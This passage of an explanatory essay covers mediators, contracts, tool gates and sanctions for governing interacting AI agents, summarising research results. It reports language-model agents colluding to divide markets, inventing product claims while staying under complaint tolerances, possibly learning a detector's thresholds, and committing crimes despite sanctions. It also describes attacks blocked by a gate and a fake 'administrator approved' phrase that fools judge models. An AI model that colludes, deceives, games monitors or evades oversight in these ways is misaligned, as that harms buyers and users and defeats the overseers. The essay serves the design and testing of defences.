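| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if both cooperated.

Now a mediator announces a plan. If both agents delegate, it will cooperate for both. If only one delegates, it will defect for that agent. A's payoffs become:

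| B's choice | A delegates | A defects | A cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Defects | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Delegates | 2 | 1 | 0 |

1. If B cooperates on its own, the mediator defects for A, which gets 3. A would get the same by defecting itself.
2. If B defects on its own, the mediator defects for A, and both get 1. A would get 0 by cooperating.
3. If B delegates, the mediator cooperates for both, and A gets 2. If A defected instead, B would be the only delegator. The mediator would then defect for B, and A would get 1.

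Delegating is never worse for either agent than the alternatives, and it is better than defecting if the other agent delegates too. This result depends on what the mediator does when only one agent delegates. If it cooperated on behalf of every agent that delegated, A could defect while B delegated and get 3 instead of 2.

Conditional promises that agents make to each other without a mediator can be circular. In an example from *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, two shops each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma each promise to match the other, they keep their promises whether they both cooperate or both defect. The mediator's plan avoids this problem because it depends only on who delegated, which the mediator knows before it acts.

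### Agents that leave as a group

Even in an equilibrium, several agents might gain by changing their strategies together. Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in mediators that prevent this. In a strong equilibrium, no group can change its strategies in a way that benefits all its members. Mutual delegation is a strong equilibrium because no outcome gives both agents more than 2, but mutual defection is not, because both agents gain if they switch to cooperation.

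*Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, Tennenholtz's 2008 summary of this work, gives a result for symmetric games, in which all agents have the same options and payoffs. With *n* agents, a mediator can achieve the highest possible welfare and withstand the departure of any group of up to *k* agents if *k*! (1 × 2 × … × *k*) divides *n*. This guarantees stability against groups of up to three when there are six agents, but not even against pairs when there are seven, though a suitable mediator may still exist. Agents with different jobs and owners rarely have identical payoffs, so a designer would have to check each case.

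### Contracts and promised payments

A binding contract leaves agents in control of their actions but changes the payoffs. Suppose both agents on the network link agree that whoever cooperates receives 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each gets 2. If only A cooperates, A gets 0 + 2 = 2 and B gets 3 − 2 = 1. If neither cooperates, each gets 1. Each agent therefore gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does.

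This is a stronger incentive than the mediator provides, because with a mediator, an agent does equally well by delegating or defecting if the other agent doesn't delegate. But a contract needs a payment that both agents value and someone to enforce it, and both agents have to accept the contract. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Jackson and Wilkie that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A mediator needs no money, but it must be able to carry out the agents' actions.

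A third party can also offer the payments itself, sometimes at no cost. In Tennenholtz's example, two agents choose between a fast service and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast service gets 6, and one alone on the slow service gets 4. If both choose the same service, they split its payoff equally. The third party promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast service, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does best on the fast service and agent 2 on the slow one, whatever the other does, so the third party never has to pay. The promises cost nothing only if the desired outcome is already an equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the third party would have to pay each agent at least 1 every time.

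*Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (Madmon and Tennenholtz, 2026) applies similar methods before the agents meet, when owners choose which agents to use. The paper uses recorded results from bargaining between 13 language models, most of them now outdated, to calculate which models two self-interested owners would choose. Limiting both owners to a selected group of Gemini models raised welfare by 11.3%. Recommending a pair of models and giving owners vouchers when both followed the advice raised it by 29.6%, at a cost equal to 10% of the original welfare. Adding one more Gemini model to the permitted group created a second equilibrium with lower welfare than no restriction.

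A mediator can raise total welfare and still leave some owners worse off. In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's invented examples, banning a price-lookup tool raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47, but the welfare of the owner who would have used the tool falls from 3.90 to 3.85, so that owner has no reason to agree to the ban. They suggest that a mediator could be required to leave nobody worse off. They also accept that some interactions don't need mediation, and that many open-source and decentralised systems have nobody who could enforce payments.

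### Testing mediators and contracts on language models

Tewolde and colleagues compared mediation and contracts with two ways of encouraging cooperation that need no third party to act for the agents. With repetition, the same agents play together repeatedly and can respond to what the others did. With reputation, agents change partners each round but can see their new partners' past behaviour. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, and agents saw the results of up to three past rounds.

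The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points and used neutral labels for the actions. Every combination of models played three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The four games were:

- **Prisoner's dilemma:** The payoffs were the same as in the network example.
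- **Public goods:** Three agents each keep or contribute one unit. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.5 and divides the result equally.
- **Traveller's dilemma:** Two agents each choose a number from 2 to 5. If they match, both get that number. Otherwise, the lower chooser gets its number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2.
- **Trust:** One agent decides whether to invest more money with the other, which decides whether to share the returns.

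For mediation, each agent proposed a plan stating which action the mediator would take for the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. Each agent voted for every plan it approved of, and the plan with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. Each agent then chose whether to delegate. Contracts were chosen similarly. Each proposed contract set a payment for every action, and the winning contract took effect only if all the agents signed it.

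The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the agents achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Method | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% | 99% |
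| Reputation, partner's history | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% | – |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' histories | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% | – |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% | 100% |

Mediation and contracts did best on average. Contracts came out ahead of mediation mostly because of the public goods game, and in the other three games the two were within about four percentage points of each other. Repetition did better than both in the trust game. Reputation became less effective when agents saw more of their partners' history, even though in theory this helps them tell an agent that cheated from one that was punishing a cheat.

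The averages also don't show how unevenly contracts divided the gain. The Gemini model without reasoning got 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, which is possible because contracts move points between agents, while Claude got 56%. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each agent gets when nobody contributes, although its results varied widely between repeats. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. An owner should therefore check which contracts an agent is allowed to sign, as well as whether contracts raise welfare.

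The last column comes from a simulation in which all six models start with equal shares of the population and owners gradually switch to models that earn more. Over 1,000 steps, this switching nearly eliminated cooperation when no method was used, but brought it close to 100% with mediation, contracts or repetition.

This suggests that competition for higher payoffs can support cooperation when the rules reward it. However, the simulation reused the recorded payoffs, so no model learned anything new, and part of the improvement came from weaker models losing share. A platform that has to accept any agent can't rely on weaker models losing share.

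### The plans that agents proposed

The models usually designed workable mediators. In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, 80–89% of proposals created an equilibrium in which everyone delegates and gets the cooperative outcome. The rate was about 22% lower in the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, mainly because of proposals from the weaker models and, in one of the two games, GPT-5.2.

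In the public goods game, a mediator that contributes even when only two agents delegate gives the third a reason to stay out. The two delegators get 1 point each, while the third agent keeps its unit and gets 2, more than the 1.5 it would get by joining. If the mediator instead contributes only when all three delegate, the third agent gets just 1 by staying out, so it does better by joining.

Contracts worked more often in that game. In 94% of proposals, cooperating was at least as good as defecting, whatever the others did. The trust game was harder, with success rates of 50–67% for every model except Claude, which reached 83%.

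A group needs only one good proposal, as long as its members recognise it. In most games, at least one proposal won unanimous approval 70–90% of the time. The exceptions were mediation in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game. Agents accepted the winning contract at higher rates still, but GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was its best choice but still chose partly at random to "stay unpredictable". It achieved 24% of the possible gain under mediation, compared with about 85% for Claude and the Gemini models. These failures may matter less with newer models, but they show that agents may not take part in a plan even when it is sound.

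### Keeping a learned mediator acceptable

A designer can write the mediator's plan by hand for a small game, but in longer or more complex games the mediator may have to learn one. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained mediators alongside agents that learned by trial and error. They found that a mediator trained only to maximise its delegators' total reward could discourage agents from delegating to it.

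One experiment added an option to the prisoner's dilemma above. The second agent could sacrifice its whole payoff so that the first got 5. That gives a total of 5, compared with 4 when both cooperate, so the simple mediator learned to usually choose the sacrifice when both agents delegated. The second agent could get 1 by defecting, so it stopped delegating.

Ivanov and colleagues therefore added two constraints:

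- **Incentive compatibility:** An agent that delegates should expect at least as much as it would get by staying out.
- **Encouragement:** An agent that stays out should expect no more than it would get by delegating.

The mediator enforces them by changing the weights in its own objective. When acting for agent *i*, it maximises:

total reward of all delegators + *λᵢ* × reward of agent *i* − Σ *μⱼ* × reward of each agent *j* that stayed out

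The weight *λᵢ* rises when agent *i* would do better by leaving, and *μⱼ* rises when agent *j* gains by staying out. Each weight falls when its constraint is more than satisfied. In the sacrifice game, the best acceptable plan is to choose cooperation half the time and sacrifice the other half. The second agent then averages a payoff of 1, the same as it gets by defecting, and welfare is 4.5. The trained mediator chose cooperation 60% of the time and sacrifice 40%. Both agents delegated at least 98% of the time, and welfare was about 4.35.

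The encouragement constraint matters in groups of three or more. In Ivanov and colleagues' public goods game, three agents could each contribute one unit, and the game doubled the contributions and divided them equally among all three. If the mediator contributed for two delegators, the third agent gained 4/3 by staying out and 1 by joining. The mediator could remove this incentive to stay out by contributing for each of the two delegators with a probability of 75%, which cut the outsider's expected gain to 1. The trained mediator learned to contribute with a probability of 77%.

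| Agents | No mediator | Reward only | With both constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

These are average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the constraints, the mediator was almost useless in the larger groups.

The length of the commitment also affects whether agents delegate. In a two-round game, one agent lost 1 point and the other gained 4 if both cooperated in the first round, while each gained 2 if both cooperated in the second. Mutual defection gave both 0. When agents could decide separately each round, the agent that stood to lose a point delegated in the first round only 1% of the time. When one decision covered both rounds, it delegated 99% of the time, because its total of 1 was better than the 0 from mutual defection. Longer commitments let a mediator offset an agent's losses with later gains,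 but they make it harder for the agent to leave if the mediator performs badly.

All of these games were simple, and Ivanov and colleagues chose them because the best outcome was already known. The results don't show whether the method works when the mediator also has to discover the best outcome in a complex environment.

### When delegation stops being worthwhile

The case for delegating assumes that the mediator follows its plan. Suppose that when both agents on the network link delegate, the mediator sometimes defects for A while cooperating for B. B then gets 0 instead of 2. If this happens with probability *p*, B expects 2(1 − *p*) from delegating and 1 from defecting, so B should delegate only if *p* is below one half. The margin for error is wide in this game, but it shrinks as the gain from cooperation shrinks. Deliberate cheating is a form of capture, and detecting it requires checks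 on the mediator.

Agents also need to know how the mediator will act. In the work by Tewolde and colleagues, agents could read exactly what the mediator would do for each number of delegators. In the work by Ivanov and colleagues, the mediator was a neural network, and agents learned what to expect from it through repeated play. An agent new to such a mediator can't easily tell whether it will protect a lone delegator. For rare, high-stakes dealings, a short written plan is probably safer than a learned one, even if it achieves less.

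Both studies assume that the mediator can work out or learn what each outcome is worth to the agents. If B values mutual cooperation at 0.5 instead of 2, it does better by defecting, and the mediator's plan can't change that. A mediator that asks agents what outcomes are worth to them gives them a reason to lie, as an auction can. *Robust Mediators in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between a strong mediator, which can verify the private information that participating agents report, and a weak one, which can't and only suggests actions. *Routing Mediators* (Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz) also treats the information available to a mediator as part of its power.

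Advice alone can still help agents coordinate. In an example from Madmon and Tennenholtz, two owners need to choose the same message format. One format gives them payoffs of 5 and 3, the other gives them 3 and 5, and a mismatch gives each −2. A mediator can toss a fair coin and recommend one format to both. Neither gains by ignoring the advice, and each has an expected payoff of 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, advice changes nothing because each player still does better by defecting.

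Even an honest mediator with a good plan may go unused. Tewolde and colleagues prove that mediation can support any outcome that every agent prefers to an existing equilibrium. The mediator chooses the better outcome if everyone delegates and returns to the old equilibrium if anyone stays out. But the proof doesn't rule out agents staying in the old equilibrium. If A expects B to defect, A gets 1 whether it delegates or defects, so both agents may keep defecting.

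A small fee makes this worse. If delegating always costs 0.10, then when B defects, A gets 0.90 by delegating and 1 by defecting, so delegating is no longer a safe choice. Charging the fee only when both agents delegate avoids this. A then gets 1.90 if B delegates and loses nothing by delegating if B doesn't.

A mediator that cooperates only when everyone delegates also works poorly in large groups, because a single agent staying out is enough to stop it from cooperating. In Ivanov and colleagues' game with 25 agents, each delegated about 93% of the time. If they decided independently, all 25 would delegate in only about 18% of games. The group still got 82% of the maximum reward because the mediator also had a plan for incomplete groups. A mediator for many agents therefore needs to keep some cooperation going when a few stay out, without giving others an incentive to do the same.

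## Enforcing the rules

A mediator acts only for agents that agree to it, but an arbiter that protects a shared pool or bans an unfair practice also has to deal with agents that would gain by breaking the rules. It can block a forbidden act before it happens, or detect it afterwards and punish the agent. Similarly, a railway can install ticket barriers, or let everyone board and fine passengers without tickets.

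*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) uses the term "regimentation" for blocking, which makes violations impossible but reduces agents' autonomy. *Governing Governance* (2017) adds that blocking works only if someone can build the barrier, and that a barrier makes no exception for emergencies, such as when a driver needs to break the speed limit. Sanctions allow exceptions, but when they fail to deter a violation, they come too late to prevent the harm.

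### Checking actions before they happen

*From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbiter-K, a gate between a language model and the tools it uses. The model can only propose actions, and the gate decides which ones run. For example, an agent might propose a command that reads a computer's password file and sends the contents to an unknown website, but the command would run only if the gate allowed it.

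1. Arbiter-K turns the command into a structured record. The record states whether the action reads, writes or executes something, and it labels the action's confidentiality, trustworthiness and risk.
2. It checks the record against permissions and budgets. A payment tool can have a spending limit that the model can't override, and a session can have a maximum computing cost.
3. It checks where the data came from. Material from outside sources, private files and the model itself carries a mark, and anything derived from marked material inherits it. Marked data can't reach a high-stakes action until a person or a fixed test clears it.
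4. It allows or refuses the action and gives the agent the reason. Here it refuses, because confidentiality is high and trustworthiness is low.

Explaining why a step was blocked lets the agent change its plan without starting again. In two sets of correctly blocked attacks, the work done before the blocked step made up 58% and 74% of the tokens (the small units of text that models process) in the full run. The explanation added only 250–300 tokens.

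Wen and colleagues tested the gate on two agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot. They replayed 1,914 recorded attacks up to a dangerous step and checked whether the system blocked it. OpenClaw's own rules blocked 6.2%, and adding Arbiter-K raised this to 93.0%. On NanoBot, the figure rose from 1.4% to 94.2%. The comparison probably overstates Arbiter-K's advantage, because the cases came from attacks that had already succeeded, which selects for steps that existing defences miss.

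On OpenClaw, rules that check each action on its own blocked 93.0% of the attacks, as many as the full set of rules. The test therefore gives little evidence that rules relating an action to earlier ones add protection.

Arbiter-K was designed to govern one agent at a time. *From Craft to Constitution* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents the earlier version of the design as governance inside an agent, not between agents. If one agent reads a private file and passes the text to another, which then emails it, a gate that checks each agent separately may miss the connection between the file and the email. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) addresses this with rules that follow such dependencies from one agent to the next.

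### What blocking costs

A gate also refuses some harmless actions. On OpenClaw, Arbiter-K reduced the share of harmless steps allowed from 92.9% to 88.8% (from 290 to 277 of 312). The paper's figures for NanoBot are inconsistent. Its text gives 2 of 194 harmless steps blocked, while a table gives rates of about 4–6%. The additional refusals on OpenClaw were mostly for delegating work to other sessions, changing calendars and sending messages outside the system. Agents need actions like these to work together, so the refusals could be more disruptive in a system with many agents.

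Checking takes time and money too. Wen and colleagues suggest matching the check to the stakes. They estimate that a fixed rule takes microseconds, a small language model costs more, a large one costs more still, and a person may take minutes or hours, but they did not measure this.

Replaying single steps also can't show how an agent behaves after a refusal. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran agents with and without a gate, on 949 tasks in each condition. A strict gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened on 78% of tool calls and reduced task success from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter gate intervened on 12% of calls and barely affected task success, but successful attacks fell only to 30, a drop that could be due to chance.

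Blocking also changed what the agents tried next. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with the gate in place. The lighter gate prevented 29 attacks and led to 22 new ones. An operator who estimates a gate's benefit from recordings of agents running without it would miss the attacks that succeed only with the gate in place.

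A gate doesn't always make agents less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on tool inputs and database contents can raise task success, because they stop errors the agent couldn't have recovered from.

### Rules that a gate can't enforce

Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule without disturbing compliant agents only if every violation happens at an identifiable step. The gate must also be able to recognise that step from what it has stored. For example, it can cap daily payments to each recipient by keeping a running total and refusing any payment that would exceed the cap. It can also stop all messages after an owner withdraws permission.

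This kind of enforcer can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The confirmation might still arrive after any delay, so there is no step at which an agent has definitely broken the rule. Refusing the payment would also stop agents that were going to confirm it. A different kind of enforcer could hold each payment until the confirmation arrives, but the payment would then happen later than the agent intended.

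Rules about meaning are also difficult to enforce because they require a judge, which will make mistakes. To ban emails that contain personal data, for example, a gate needs a judge that recognises personal data. Agents or attackers can also mislead the judge. When Ray added a short phrase to harmful requests to suggest that an administrator had already approved them, the share missed rose by 20–60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 language models tested as judges.

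Rules about the order of actions need a record of what has already happened, so checks on individual requests can't express them. *VIGIL* (2026) provides a language for such rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rules may depend on parts of the record that an attacker can write to. Enforcing them therefore also requires protecting the record.

Some violations consist of acts that are harmless individually. For example, two firms can divide a market by each gradually leaving one product to the other. No single production decision breaks a rule, and the pattern appears only over many rounds. An arbiter could block this by setting every firm's output, but it would then be a central controller. Otherwise, it has to detect the pattern and punish the firms.

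### How large a sanction has to be

Suppose an agent gains *G* by breaking a rule, the chance of detection and punishment is *p*, and the sanction costs the agent *S*. On average, breaking the rule brings *G* − *pS* and obeying it brings 0. Breaking the rule therefore doesn't pay if:

*pS* ≥ *G*

If an agent gains 20 by breaking a rule and the chance of detection is one in four, the sanction has to be at least 80. At 60, the expected loss is only 15, so the agent gains 5 on average. A sanction of 40 is enough if the arbiter can raise the chance of detection to one in two, but it has to be 400 if the chance is only one in twenty.

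A large sanction can't always make up for poor detection, because an agent can lose only what it has. If an agent has just 50 at stake and gains 20 from each violation, the arbiter must catch at least 40% of violations to deter it. The gain and the chance of detection must also cover the same period. If an agent gains 20 every round and the arbiter has a one-in-four chance of catching it in each five-round period, the sanction must offset a gain of 100, so it has to be at least 400.

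False accusations weaken deterrence as well as harming honest agents. If the arbiter wrongly punishes an honest agent with probability *q*, obeying the rule brings −*qS* instead of 0, and the condition becomes:

(*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ *G*

If breaking a rule gains an agent 20 and the arbiter punishes violators a quarter of the time, a sanction of 80 cancels the expected gain. If the arbiter also wrongly punishes honest agents 5% of the time, the sanction has to rise to 100, and an honest agent loses an average of 5 each time the arbiter checks it.

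### A ladder of sanctions

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues apply the deterrence condition to firms that collude. They use a governance graph, a public set of rules that lists each status a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. The system works as follows:

1. Before trading starts, the arbiter publishes the graph, the fines and the conditions for returning to good standing.
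2. After each round, a detection program examines public market data. It looks for firms that change output together, firms whose output stays unusually similar, products dominated by one firm, and firms that specialise in one product. The program uses fixed thresholds and no language model.
3. If the data crosses the thresholds, the program opens a case and attaches the evidence.
4. The published rules determine which move the case calls for. An enforcement program checks that the graph permits that move from the firm's current status, then applies and records it.
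5. Each firm receives a notice every round with its own status, the other firm's status, any penalties and what it must do to recover.

| Status | Consequence | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A public notice with no financial cost | The warning expires |
| Fined | A fine of 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and at least $200 | Sustained recovery, or credits that reduce the fine |
| Suspended | No production for a fixed period, such as five rounds | The suspension expires |

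A firm earns a credit after two consecutive rounds of recovery and can spend it to lower its fine by one level. It can hold up to three credits, which lose value over time. The arbiter refuses relief while the market is too concentrated, which means that the squares of each firm's share of a product's output add up to more than 0.65. With two firms, this limit allows one to have up to about 77% of the output.

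The early steps on the ladder are too weak to deter collusion by themselves. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit from 100 to 120 per round. Leaving aside the minimum fine, the three fines would cost it 42, 90 and 120. With a one-in-four chance of detection, a penalty must reach 80 to offset the gain of 20, so the warning and the first fine work only if the firm expects heavier penalties to follow. Starting small makes mistakes less harmful, because a false warning costs an honest firm nothing and gives it time to change whatever looked suspicious.

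Giving penalized firms a way to recover also matters for deterrence, because a firm that expects to lose all its profit whatever it does has no reason to stop colluding.

### The market-division experiment

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested the graph on simulated markets with two firms and two products. Language models ran the firms, choosing how much of each product to make. The firms couldn't communicate, but both could see past prices, quantities, profits and market shares. The researchers prompted the models to maximise long-run profit.

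The experiment compared three conditions. In the first, firms had no rules against collusion. In the second, the prompt banned collusion, market division and restricting output, but violations carried no penalty. The third used the governance graph. The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three of the six combinations tested and different models in the other three. Each combination ran 15 times per condition, for a total of 90 runs in each.

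The study graded collusion from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and concentration with their levels in the competitive equilibrium. For instance, a run counted as severe if specialisation was more than 150% above its equilibrium level.

| Outcome | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
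| Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The graph reduced the mean tier in all six combinations. The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for two Grok firms but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for two GPT firms.

This is good evidence that the whole package worked in this market. It doesn't show how much the fines contributed, because firms under the graph also received a notice each round advising them to diversify. Firms under the ban received a notice of what not to do, but no feedback on their conduct. Testing the same notices without fines would help separate the two effects. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues chose the fines and credits through trial runs in the same kind of market. They collected new data for the final comparison, but other markets may need different settings.

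Many firms kept breaking the rules despite the fines. Across the 90 runs, the arbiter issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It also rejected 244 requests for suspension because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. Firms rarely used credits to regain good standing, earning only 30 and spending 24.

### False accusations and lost output

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues don't report a rate of false accusations. They set the thresholds to keep such errors low and accepted that the detector would miss some early collusion. Even so, 81 of the 90 runs included at least one warning, fine or suspension. Forty-three runs ended in the "mild" tier, the lowest that occurred under the graph, so at least 34 of those mild runs included a sanction. The firms in those runs may have colluded and then stopped, or the arbiter may have punished ordinary competition, and the published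 totals don't show which.

Enforcement's effect on output is also unclear. Average profit fell by 16%, which could reflect lower prices for buyers, the fines, or both. When there are only two firms, suspending one for dividing the market gives the other a temporary monopoly.

Noisier evidence can lead to penalties that hurt honest agents. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers whose language-model agents wrote their product listings and often invented features. The platform couldn't check the claims and had to rely on customer complaints, some of which were mistaken. When it penalized sellers in response to every complaint, honest sellers lost 4–11% of their sales.

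Yang and colleagues avoided this loss by ignoring complaints up to a tolerance level and penalising only the excess:

penalty = *c*(1 + *λr*) × max(0, complaint rate − *τ*)

Here *c* sets the overall strength of the penalty, *r* is the seller's reputation and *τ* is the tolerance, about 7.5% in their market. The factor *λ* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers are less likely to question what these sellers claim. With this rule, honest sellers kept all their sales.

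### Learning the detector instead of the rule

A tolerance level also gives dishonest agents room to cheat. In Yang and colleagues' market, suppose a share *f* of a seller's added claims is false. Misled buyers complain with probability *d*, and satisfied buyers complain by mistake with probability *q*. If the platform sets its tolerance 50% above *q*, a seller avoids any penalty as long as:

*df* + *q*(1 − *f*) ≤ 1.5*q*, or *f* ≤ 0.5*q* / (*d* − *q*)

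If *d* is 30% and *q* is 5%, one added claim in ten can be false without penalty. If *q* is 10%, the share rises to one in four. Protecting honest sellers from noisy evidence therefore makes it easier to cheat without consequences.

When Yang and colleagues told language-model sellers to stay just below the tolerance, the models made up 47–77% of their added claims, exceeded the tolerance and lost reputation. They misled 24–35% of buyers under the graded penalty, compared with 52–71% under a rule that acted only once complaints crossed a threshold. A perfectly calculating seller would have stayed within the tolerance and misled only about 2%. More capable agents may come closer to this strategy, which would make each one harder to catch but less harmful.

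The market-division experiment can't rule out that firms learned to evade the detector. Their notices listed what the arbiter monitored. Specialisation and concentration were used both to trigger sanctions and to measure the result, so a firm that learned to keep them low would appear to have stopped colluding even if it hadn't.

Suppose competition would lead each of two firms to make 40 units of each product, but each makes only 30. Buyers pay higher prices, but the study's collusion tier would be 0 because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The detector's signal for unusually similar output might catch this, but it might also flag two honest firms with similar costs. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that firms may game fixed thresholds. A better test would also measure something that doesn't trigger sanctions, such as the price buyers pay.

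Firms could also exploit the ways to return to good standing. In the experiment, the first sanction came in about the fifth round on average, and in one logged case a warning still had six rounds to run. If the arbiter disregards expired warnings, a firm could collude for five rounds, comply for six and repeat the cycle without paying a fine. An arbiter can prevent this by starting repeat offenders with a harsher sanction, but its mistakes would then have longer-lasting effects.

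### Agents that don't respond to sanctions

The deterrence condition assumes that an agent cares about the sanction and connects it with its own actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested this in a simulated town of ten agents, all using the same Grok model. The agents could work, vote, make friends or commit crimes such as theft and arson.

In eight runs where the system refused every criminal action, agents attempted 124 crimes and committed none. In five runs without enforcement, they committed 191. Punishing crimes afterwards didn't reduce that number. Agents committed 267 crimes under one version of the punishment system and 260 under another.

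Part of the problem was that agents had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues then allowed reports from anywhere, and agents reported about a third of crimes. When a signed record of every action served as evidence, the system proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. Agents also committed fewer crimes with the record (118 compared with 154), but the prompts in that condition also told them that a reported crime was always proven.

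The expected penalty was still too low. An agent gained 80 points of influence by intimidating another and lost 210 if a report against it was proven. The chance of being reported was one in three, so the expected loss was only about 69 points, even if every report could be proven from the record. Removing the incentive would have required a sanction of about 240 points.

A larger sanction might not have stopped the main offender, though. This agent, whose instructions called for "productive conflict", committed 86% of the crimes in this second test and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It treated being reported as more conflict. Across all offenders, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Blocking avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on reports.

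Blocking had limits here too. In one run that allowed a fixed number of each crime, agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. A ban therefore has to cover the likely substitutes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested enforcement tools they had designed themselves, with only one model and one persistent offender, so the results may not hold for agents with more ordinary goals.

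Other experiments also suggest that sanctions designed for people may not work on language models. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compared people and language models in a game where players contribute to a common fund. Letting players punish each other raised human contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, the game's currency, but slightly lowered the contributions of models of every size tested.

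In Yang and colleagues' market, the reputation penalty alone barely changed how often agents lied. Lying fell sharply only when the system also prompted an agent to reconsider its recent behaviour after its score dropped. Without a lasting reminder, agents started lying again once their reputation recovered. The notices in the market-division experiment may have had a similar effect, since they reminded firms of their status and penalties every round and advised them how to recover. Those firms were also instructed to maximise profit, so a fine worked against their goal.

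Before relying on sanctions, an operator should check that the agents respond to them. If an agent doesn't, the penalty needs to reach its owner, who can change its instructions or replace it.

### Escaping a sanction under a new name

A sanction works only if it stays with the offender. If an agent can abandon its identity and return under a new one for a cost of *k*, it will do so whenever *k* is less than the sanction. The deterrence condition then becomes:

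*p* × min(*S*, *k*) ≥ *G*

With a gain of 20, a one-in-four chance of detection and a sanction of 80, an agent no longer profits on average from breaking the rule. But if it can escape the sanction by buying a new identity for 5, its expected loss falls from 20 to 1.25. That leaves an expected profit of 18.75, and raising the sanction doesn't reduce it.

An agent can escape a bad reputation, a suspension or its place on the ladder by taking a new identity, but fines that the arbiter collects immediately are harder to escape. The market-division experiment avoided this problem because no firm could enter or leave. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list changing identities among the open problems in controlling collusion.

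An arbiter can apply sanctions to owners if it can tell which agents belong to whom. It can also require every new agent to post a deposit, which the agent forfeits if it commits a violation. In this example, a deposit of 80 would restore deterrence, but it would also tie up honest owners' money and might keep smaller owners out. Starting every newcomer with a low reputation has a similar drawback.

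Blocking depends less on identity, because a gate can stop a forbidden action no matter who proposes it. Per-agent limits are an exception, because an owner can get around them by starting more agents, as with shares of compute.

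## How an arbiter breaks down without being corrupted

An arbiter can fail even if every agent obeys it and nobody tries to influence its rulings. It may receive more cases than it can handle, go offline, or rule on outdated information. These faults can look like deliberate favouritism, because an agent that never gets a ruling can't easily tell whether the arbiter is biased or has broken down.

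### Overload

Suppose an arbiter needs two seconds on average to settle a case, and each pair of agents comes into conflict once every 1,000 seconds on average. A system of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of new cases per second is:

*λ* = *n*(*n* − 1) / 2,000

The arbiter can settle *μ* = 0.5 cases per second. In the simplest queueing model, the mean delay from request to ruling is 1/(*μ* − *λ*), where *λ* is the number of cases arriving per second.

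| Agents | Pairs | New cases per second | Arbiter's time in use | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 0.190 | 38% | 3 seconds |
| 30 | 435 | 0.435 | 87% | 15 seconds |
| 32 | 496 | 0.496 | 99% | 250 seconds |
| 33 | 528 | 0.528 | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

With 33 agents, the backlog grows by about 100 cases an hour.

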